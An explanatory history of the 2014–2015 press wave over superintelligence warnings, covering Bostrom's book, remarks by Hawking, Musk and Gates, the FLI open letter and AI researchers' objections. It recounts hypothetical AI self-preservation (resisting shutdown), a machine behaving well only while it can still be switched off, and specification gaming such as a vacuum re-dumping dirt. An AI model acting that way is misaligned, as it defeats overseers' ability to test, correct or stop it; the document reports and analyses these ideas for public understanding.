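# The mainstream press wave on superintelligence warnings, 2014 to 2015

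## Bostrom's book and the remarks that made headlines

Between the spring of 2014 and the end of 2015, large newspapers, magazines and broadcasters took up a warning that had until then circulated mostly among philosophers, a few computer scientists and science fiction readers. The warning was that people might one day build machines more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The coverage drew on a few sources: the book *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom; short statements by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, none of whom did AI research; and an open letter from AI researchers, published in January 2015.

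### What Bostrom argued

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. Its central argument has four steps, but most of the remarks that newspapers reported included one of them or none.

The argument starts from the intelligence explosion, an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, quotes Good's prediction that human intelligence would be left "far behind". Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the design effort going into the system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to being improved ("recalcitrance"). Once the machine does most of the design work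 itself, optimization power grows with the machine's ability, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

Bostrom then argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine would not necessarily develop humane values. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It gets better and better at making them, but its goal stays the same.

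The book also describes instrumental goals, which are useful whatever the final goal is. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) lists three of them: acquiring resources, self-preservation and improving one's own thinking. The paper-clip machine needs matter, and people are made of matter. People can also switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so it has a reason to stop them even without hatred or a wish to rebel.

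Bostrom calls the task of ensuring that a superintelligent machine does what people want the control problem. Even simple instructions can go wrong. In one example from The Week's excerpt, a machine told to make people smile may put electrodes in their facial muscles. Testing is of limited help, because a machine with bad goals and good judgement would behave well for as long as people could still shut it down. If the intelligence explosion is fast, people may not get a second attempt. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

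Every step of the book's argument is conditional, and reviewers and AI researchers later disputed most of them. The book does not argue against building such machines, and Bostrom told the Washington Post that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

### The events in order

- April 2014: the Huffington Post runs an op-ed on superintelligent machines by Hawking and three other scientists.
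- 1 May 2014: The Independent, a London newspaper, runs nearly the same text.
- May 2014: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Massachusetts non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, holds its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
- July 2014: *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain.
- 2–3 August 2014: Musk recommends the book on Twitter.
- 24 October 2014: Musk speaks of "summoning the demon" at MIT.
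- 2 December 2014: the BBC publishes its interview with Hawking.
- January 2015: FLI holds a meeting in Puerto Rico from the 2nd to the 5th and publishes an open letter on research priorities. Musk gives the institute $10 million.
- 28 January 2015: Gates answers a question about superintelligence on Reddit.
- July 2015: FLI names the 37 research teams that will share the first grants, and publishes a second open letter, against autonomous weapons.
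- October 2015: Hawking answers readers' questions about AI on Reddit.
- December 2015: the Washington Post runs its long article on Bostrom and Tegmark.

The entries for FLI follow its own chronology, Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, and the institute's year-end review by Conn (2015), in *2015*.

### One op-ed, two headlines

Hawking and Tegmark wrote the op-ed with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Frank Wilczek, a physicist and Nobel laureate. Tegmark put it together and recruited the others, according to the Washington Post. The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher, prompted the piece.

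"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", as the Huffington Post titled it, seems to have attracted little attention there. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which counted three of the authors among its advisers, gave it a one-sentence notice. A few bloggers quoted passages, including Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent in London then published its version, *Stephen Hawking*, under a headline that began with his name and ended with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Trade and business outlets picked it up within days. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* mentioned the co-authors in its headline, but CNBC's headline named only Hawking. As the Washington Post's reporter recalled it, the CNBC headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking", and the reporter thought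 this was when everyone began to pay attention.

The May version differs little from the passage that Wei copied in April. It changes the aliens' "text message" to a "message", drops the word "small" before "non-profit institutes", and cuts an aside about scientists, industrialists and generals. Both versions make the same argument. They begin with the benefits of AI, which might include an end to war, disease and poverty, then turn to autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and finally Good's self-improving machines. The four wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the question.

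The CNBC headline kept only one part of this. The closest sentence in the op-ed says that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The headline dropped that condition, which was the reason for writing the piece, and three of the four authors, including the only AI researcher. The authors also left out a connection to FLI. The op-ed names it among the few institutes working on the problem, but the biographical note in The Independent introduces Tegmark as an MIT professor and author without mentioning that he was then founding FLI.

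Putting Hawking's name in the headline probably helped the May version draw more attention than the April one, which had already listed him in the byline. Time later referred to "a May column", and Quartz to a piece for the Independent. But other things had changed too. The Independent had different readers in a different country, the film had been out for longer, and a subheading now warned that AI might be the last event in human history. The May version may also have benefited from any interest the April one had stirred up. The evidence for the gap in attention is which version later articles quoted, which is weaker than a count of readers.

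### Musk: a tweet and an answer at MIT

Musk's part began in early August 2014, when he tweeted that *Superintelligence* was "worth reading", that "we need to be super careful with AI", and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that people were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

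The tweets point to a book of several hundred pages but contain none of its argument, so a reporter had to decide how much of the book to include. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both tweets in full, under a headline that replaced AI with robots. ABC News's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) opened by telling readers that Musk feared AI most, more than nuclear war, which is a stronger claim than "potentially". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* kept "potentially" in its headline and noted that people had shared or liked the tweet thousands of times.

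Musk was already worried about AI before the book came out. In June, he told CNBC that he invested in AI partly to "keep an eye on what's going on", and that he saw a possible "dangerous outcome". He, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher were among the backers of a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain.

The more famous remark came on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Most of the questions were about space travel, according to a Mashable passage quoted in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014). A little over an hour in, someone in the audience asked whether Musk had plans to enter the field of AI, and whether the technology was close to ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* printed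 the exchange. Musk said that people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that." He was "increasingly inclined" to want regulators to oversee the field, "maybe at the national and international level", so that nobody did "something very foolish". He then compared AI research to "summoning the demon", and described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure that he can control it. The remark does not look prepared. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he was still so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

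Musk's answer contained a guess, a tentative policy proposal and a joke about horror stories. Most of the headlines used the joke. The Independent's report, *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, opened by describing AI, in quotation marks, as the "biggest existential threat there is", although the next paragraph gave Musk's actual sentence, which he had phrased as a guess. The report did not mention regulation. Kedmey's (2014) report for Time, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, did mention it, but said Musk was calling for an international framework and speaking "in no uncertain terms", although he had used the words "guess", "probably", "inclined" and "maybe". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* said the oversight was meant to keep machines from enslaving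 humanity, a purpose Musk had not given.

The remark about regulation was the only one of his that a government could have acted on, but readers may well have missed it.

### Hawking and the speech software

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. On 2 December 2014 Intel presented a new version of his system, with word prediction by the British company SwiftKey, and he gave interviews for the launch. The BBC asked him about the upgrade and the basic form of AI inside it. He replied that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful. Then he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

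This is Good's intelligence explosion in three sentences. The press, and here Hawking, used "full" AI for what researchers call human-level AI, a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Hawking's answer doesn't mention goals, so a reader learns that machines would overtake people but not why that should kill anyone. That gap was easily filled with ideas from films, as in the South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind*. Hawking supplied the missing step himself ten months later, when he told a questioner on Reddit that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". His example, as summarized in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), was an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project whose builders have nothing against ants.

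BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* dropped "full" from its headline, but the article itself was fairly careful. It explained what had prompted the warning and quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he also thought full AI would arrive within decades and could not rule out that it would destroy us. His reply was already in the first version the BBC put online, about four hours before a small revision. The interviewer also wrote a follow-up, BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, in which SwiftKey's co-founder, Ben Medlock, welcomed Hawking's intervention and advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt".

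The wire services left out most of this. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) cut the interview to a few sentences, keeping his remark that "primitive forms" of AI had been useful but omitting the speech software and Carpenter. In newspapers that printed the agency's version, Hawking appeared to have warned of the possible end of mankind unprompted.

That picture is wrong about the occasion, but the warning wasn't a stray reply to a technical question either. Accounts of the question differ. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a critical response by an AI expert, says Hawking was asked how far engineers had come towards creating AI, which is a broader question than one about typing. He also said the same thing elsewhere that day. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reported from the Intel launch that AI could become "a real danger in the not-too-distant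 future" if it learned to improve its own design. The sentence about slow biological evolution is word for word the same there as in the BBC interview. Hawking composed his speech slowly, with a cursor, so he had very likely written that sentence in advance and meant people to hear it.

### Gates and the "few decades"

Gates was the last to comment and said the least. On 28 January 2015, he took questions on Reddit, where a user called beastcoin asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be and whether encrypting the whole internet might help. Gates did not address the question about encryption. He said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and that the concern would come "a few decades after that". He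 said he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

The few decades Gates mentioned start at the end of the first stage, not in 2015, so he was describing something a long way off. The week before, he had also told the online magazine Backchannel that he did not want to "stop things or slow things down". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* was unusual in printing that remark next to his Reddit answer, and its headline fairly paraphrases the last sentence of that answer.

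Other articles strayed further from what Gates had said. *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015), in Australia's The New Daily, said he was worried about "super robots". The Week's *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans* also quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who did not expect people to lose control of such machines. Quartz ran *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, but Gates had not used the word "scary" or mentioned Hawking. All of these articles quoted his timetable below the headline.

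Gates has since become far more alarmed, and headlines that overstated his concern in 2015 would now be about right. In August 2026 he told Axios that "the bad stuff is imminent" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026), and in a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) he said he wanted the risks to be "the world's top priority".

### How one remark led to the next

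By the end of 2014 the press had begun to print these quotations together. In December Time ran a round-up of "5 Very Smart People" who thought that AI could bring the apocalypse: Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the writer James Barrat and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Each got a paragraph with a quotation or two, Vinge's from a 1993 essay. Time said that Hawking "wrote" the alien-message passage, without mentioning that the op-ed had three other authors. It ended Bostrom's entry with "a Disneyland without children", which it used to illustrate a world whose machines had exterminated us. In the book the image describes an advanced economy in which nobody is conscious any more, so nobody is there to enjoy it. The round-up made a twenty-year-old essay, a guess from a question session and a long philosophical argument look like the same answer to the same question.

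Daily reporters also linked new warnings to earlier ones, though in less space. In August, Digital Trends presented Musk's tweets as a sign that he felt the same way as Hawking. The BBC's December article on Hawking's warning said he was "not alone" and cited Musk's claim that AI is "our biggest existential threat", omitting that Musk had offered this as a guess. In January, Gates was described as "joining" the other two. This is ordinary newsroom practice, and it gives readers context. It also meant that reporters repeated the old remarks with every new one, usually in their shortest form, and that each story could report a growing list.

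The people on the list were less independent of one another than they appeared. Musk had directed people to Bostrom in a tweet, Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Tegmark had recruited Hawking for the op-ed. Scientific American even wrote that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to Tegmark's initiative. That is fair for the op-ed but fits the later remarks poorly, since Musk was answering an audience member, Hawking a BBC reporter and Gates an anonymous Reddit user. Musk had also told CNBC of his concern within weeks of FLI's launch. The three men had some reading and acquaintances in common, and reporters kept asking them about the subject.

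Hawking's sentence has stayed in circulation the longest. The New York Post ran it as a story again on 1 May 2023, exactly nine years after the op-ed appeared in The Independent. The fact-checking site Snopes confirmed that Hawking, who died in 2018, had said it to the BBC in 2014.

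## The open letter, Musk's gift and the dispute over their coverage

While reporters were collecting warnings from famous people, FLI was trying to get AI researchers to discuss the subject with one another. Roughly 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, over the first weekend of January 2015. According to the journalist Erik Sofge's Popular Science article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months, told no reporters about it and afterwards would not release a full list of guests. FLI later published the names. It explains on its page about the meeting, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), that it kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission because it wanted candid discussion.

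AI developers played a large part in the meeting. The three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier, sat on the organising committee with Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to pay for it. A morning of overview talks was followed by four long sessions: one on jobs and the economy, one on law and ethics, and two on machines as clever as people or cleverer. One of these two covered how and when people might create human-level AI. The other, on Sunday afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its speakers were Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

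### What the researchers signed

FLI released its open letter on Sunday 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 initial signatories, including Russell, Horvitz, the DeepMind founders and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. Hawking and Musk also signed, as did longtime superintelligence researchers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the page that carries the letter, also lists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading neural network researchers. A week after its release, the letter had more than 4,000 signatures.

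The letter has four paragraphs, mostly about recent progress and possible benefits, which might include the end of disease and poverty. Only two phrases sound cautious. The signatories thought it important to research how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and they wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They recommended "expanded research" to that end. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety".

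*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research document attached to the letter, spent roughly its first half on problems with existing or expected systems: unemployment, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means protecting a system against manipulation by outsiders, and control means being able to correct a running system.

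Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Bostrom's machine that puts electrodes in people's faces to make them smile has the same fault, with worse results.

More than a third of the text covers long-term priorities, where the three authors returned to the same four problems for systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that the research was worthwhile even if such systems were unlikely, as long as the chance was "non-negligible", just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They took up Bostrom's point that a machine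 may have reason to avoid being switched off, and proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

Superintelligence comes up by name only in the last half page or so, which consists largely of two quotations. One is from an AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on it. The other is from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence and raises the possibility that "we could one day lose control of AI systems". That half page is about 6 percent of the eight-page document, but other parts arguably concern superintelligence too. The argument about shutdown, for example, would make little sense for a simple machine such as a vacuum cleaner.

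### From "pitfalls" to "protect mankind"

The first reports appeared within a day. Statt (2015) opened CNET's article, headlined "Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines", with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt said was still decades away. Statt described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI did not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no pledge and no plan to coordinate anything.

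The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was even less accurate, because the signatories had asked for more research. The article itself quoted the letter correctly and mentioned the threat to jobs, but it closed with three paragraphs on Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race. Readers could easily have mistaken that warning for the letter's message.

Other newsrooms worked from the same text without making these mistakes. Agence France-Presse ran *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), which is close to what the signatories wanted, although the version on the science news site Phys.org had a picture of a humanoid robot. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* was calmer still, but its subheading mentioned AI "developing beyond human control".

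Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, quoted another headline, "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence", and explained how reporters had misread the open letter. He said many of his colleagues had signed it to show that they cared about avoiding pitfalls, but reporters took the phrase about systems doing "what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something they could not control.

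The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, presented the letter as a response to the concerns of Hawking and Musk, and quoted Hawking's sentence to the BBC and the guess Musk made at MIT. The dates do not fit this well, because FLI must have started planning the meeting by July 2014, before either man made those remarks. Both men also signed the letter.

Wired spoke to people who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting and ran the headline "AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". This was also alarming, but it was better supported than CNET's headline because it was about the people at the meeting, who had spent an afternoon on the intelligence explosion. Some of them were worried. The headline would have been wrong as a description of everyone who signed the letter.

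### Sofge's charge and his correction

Writing in Popular Science within the week, Sofge attacked the coverage. He complained that CNET and the BBC had not interviewed anyone who worked on the letter and had instead used old quotations from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. He called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and wrote of journalists in general, "They are lying to you." A user of the technology site Slashdot called malachiorion, evidently Sofge himself, said in a summary titled *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (2015) that reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose".

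Unlike the reporters he criticised, Sofge had called people involved. Selman told him the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to near-term concerns, such as the risk that a mortgage company's software might dig too far into an applicant's data and break privacy law. Selman accepted that people could worry about superintelligence too, but said it was "not that big of a worry for us", and thought "a few people" could study it as a pure research question. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

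Sofge was right about the two headlines, as anyone can check against the letter, but he had no evidence of lying. He himself attributed the lack of interviews to speed and to a tactical decision "(whether conscious or not)", and a reporter who misreads a document in a hurry is careless rather than dishonest.

Selman was also too quick to treat superintelligence as something the press had added. He acknowledged that the research document had a section on it, but said that the researchers who were extremely concerned were "in the extreme minority", without giving a number. Many of the signatories probably shared his view, but FLI had other priorities. On 14 January, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described the institute as "currently focusing on potential risks from the development of human-level artificial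 intelligence". Daniel Dewey, who wrote the research document with two others, was a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. A reporter who checked who had published the letter and why would have come across superintelligence almost at once.

On 15 January, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research. In a video he said that some of the possible negative outcomes were severe, and that "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." Sofge updated his article to say that he had clearly "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". By offering the second explanation, he partly took back the correction. Musk's video is good evidence of his own views and weaker evidence of FLI's, but the programme in Puerto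 Rico and the research document already supported the correction. Sofge did not remove the accusation of lying.

The two accounts of the letter's purpose conflict less than the dispute suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) headed CSER, which had helped to organise the meeting. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. "But we need that time", he added, and he proposed using it to start on today's problems of understanding and controlling AI systems. On this view, research on self-driving cars and trading software is useful now and also helps prepare for much more powerful AI. Selman and Bostrom could both sign the four-paragraph letter without agreeing on how much that preparation mattered.

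FLI does not seem to have held the coverage against anyone. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), its short notice about the letter, listed the CNET and BBC reports as sample media coverage, along with Sofge's attack on them. Some AI researchers remained suspicious of the project, and Littman's essay had a section headed "Countering the anti-AI cause". At the end of the year, AI Magazine published a revised version of the research document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (the later online copy is dated 2016). In a reply added to this version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that they "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI".

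### Where the $10 million went

Musk, who had also signed the letter, gave it as his reason for the donation. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him from the announcement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. "Safety" was his own word for the letter's contents. CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, said that most of the money would pay for technical AI research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. According to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), FLI planned a competition in which anybody could submit a proposal.

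The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) began by saying that Musk had donated the money "to help save the world – or so he thinks". Further down, the article was more informative than most, explaining Bostrom's control problem and pointing out that FLI did not want to halt AI research. It also quoted Tallinn, who compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where steering matters as well as acceleration. Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015) included this article, too, in FLI's list of coverage.

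FLI announced its first grants on 1 July, awarding nearly $7 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation. Howie Lempel, one of its researchers on global catastrophic risks, had been in Puerto Rico, according to the participants' biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). A news report reprinted by the Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, mentioned Open Philanthropy in one sentence and named only Musk in its headline.

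The largest grant, about $1.5 million, went to a joint centre of Bostrom's institute and CSER. Bostrom said the centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", including systems that exceed human capabilities in most areas. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the money would make his institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Both recipients had ties to the funders, as Bostrom sat on FLI's advisory board and Musk advised CSER, but the university said all applications had gone through a thorough academic review.

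The centre alone received a little over a fifth of the first-round funding. A study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000, or about 2 percent. Many of the other projects are harder to classify as near-term or long-term work. Several were about building ethics and human values into AI systems, which could help with either. Still, the biggest single award went to the subject that Selman had called "not that big of a worry" in January. The report headlined "evil AI" quoted Tegmark as saying that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

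### The letter on autonomous weapons

Later in July, FLI published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The January research document had only listed as open questions whether anyone could define such weapons precisely and enforce a ban on them. The more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers who signed the July letter wanted the United Nations to support a ban. They were concerned about weapons that governments might soon build and use deliberately. This concern did not depend on an intelligence explosion or on machines with unintended goals, so researchers who considered superintelligence science fiction could also sign.

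Musk, Hawking, Tallinn and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed this letter. The Conversation explained the proposed ban clearly, then reminded readers that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had recently warned about the dangers of AI to mankind. It added that Wozniak, at least, thought people would be fine if robots took over, because the robots would keep them as pets.

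## What AI researchers objected and how longer articles judged the dispute

Many AI researchers thought the warnings were mistaken, and from late 2014 some of them said so in essays and interviews. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) observed that the people who see no problem with AI "tend to work in artificial intelligence", although several of the AI researchers he interviewed were worried. The objectors included some of the best-known people in the field, and their reasons differed.

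### "Overpopulation on the planet Mars"

The most quoted objection came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he was not "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people might one day settle Mars and die there of pollution, but that nobody could do anything useful about it now. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

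Ng also had a technical reason. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. A year later, he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2016), he said there that he didn't object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

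Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, was more specific about dates. In his essay *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. Impacts of that size happen perhaps once in a hundred million years, so his comparison put the chance well below one in four million. He argued that AI was at a very early stage, and in a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that programs could not pass science tests for fourth-graders. This was a fair description of AI in 2014, but it does not justify putting the odds of full AI by 2039 at one in millions.

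Etzioni was more cautious when Khatchadourian interviewed him. He said nobody responsible would expect "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years, but that most computer scientists saw no reason it shouldn't happen within a million years. He did not rule out that he and others were wrong about the rate of progress, but he asked to see evidence.

Stuart Russell answered with a story from physics, which he told AI researchers as a warning that a breakthrough can come overnight. In 1933, Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When he went to discuss it with Rutherford, Rutherford threw him out. About a decade later, other scientists used the idea to build the atomic bomb.

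The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about timing, but Russell chose it because of how it ended. AI researchers have often made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. Those who founded the field in 1955 expected one summer's work to produce a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement. A forecast by Tomaso Poggio of MIT supports Russell's side better. In October 2014, Poggio said that getting a machine to describe what an image shows would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "People shopping at an outdoor market". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.

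In 2016 Etzioni argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of the respondents, 67.5 percent had chosen "more than 25 years", which Etzioni treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon and therefore as no threat. Russell had given that answer himself, even though he was worried about the risk. Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers did ask about the outcome, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had explicitly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near. Etzioni replied that "time will tell".

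Delaying work on a distant danger is safe only if people will see it coming. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the AI company Numenta, assumed that they would. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quoted him as saying that there would be no intelligence explosion, and that "we can easily change direction should new existential threats appear". Bostrom doubted that people would notice in time. He told Khatchadourian that researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", without alarming anyone. But because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are nearly identical, he said, the next step might be radically superintelligent.

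### The forecasts of 2015 and the record since

Bart Selman, who had told Popular Science in January 2015 that superintelligence was not much of a worry, also gave technical reasons. He expected machines to reach human level in some respects, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and thought there might be "fundamental barriers". He also doubted that a machine could set off an intelligence explosion just by acquiring more computing power, because the difficulty of a problem can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

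AI has since overcome the barriers Selman suspected in programming and mathematics. By late 2026 it wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

The "too early" objection was wrong. Etzioni's ten-year period ended in 2025, and the systems of that time were much more than remotely like AI. His 25-year period runs until 2039, but the asteroid comparison is no longer defensible. Ng's timescale of centuries also looks like a poor guide to when the subject would become pressing.

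Fast progress alone does not show that people will lose control of AI, which also depends on other steps in Bostrom's argument, including what goals the machines have and whether people can correct them. Nor does it resolve Selman's doubt about the intelligence explosion, since a machine can program very well without improving itself ever faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that, despite advances in AI, Ng still considered talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated.

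In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton thought AI was far off but was pessimistic about its effects. He told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London that he expected it "no sooner than 2070". He also said he was in "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. When Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

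### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni also raised an objection that did not depend on timing. He wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a clever enough computer will form its own goals and have its own will. He compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he argued, did not make IBM's Watson program want to play *Wheel of Fortune*. He described viruses and cyber-weapons as autonomous but not intelligent.

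Michael Littman made a point similar to Sherman's when he dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". This is a good reply to many of the headlines and to the films behind them. But Bostrom's machines resist shutdown for the sake of a goal that somebody gave them, not because they wake up. The risk comes from giving a powerful system a badly specified objective, and Dafoe and Russell accordingly wrote that it "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

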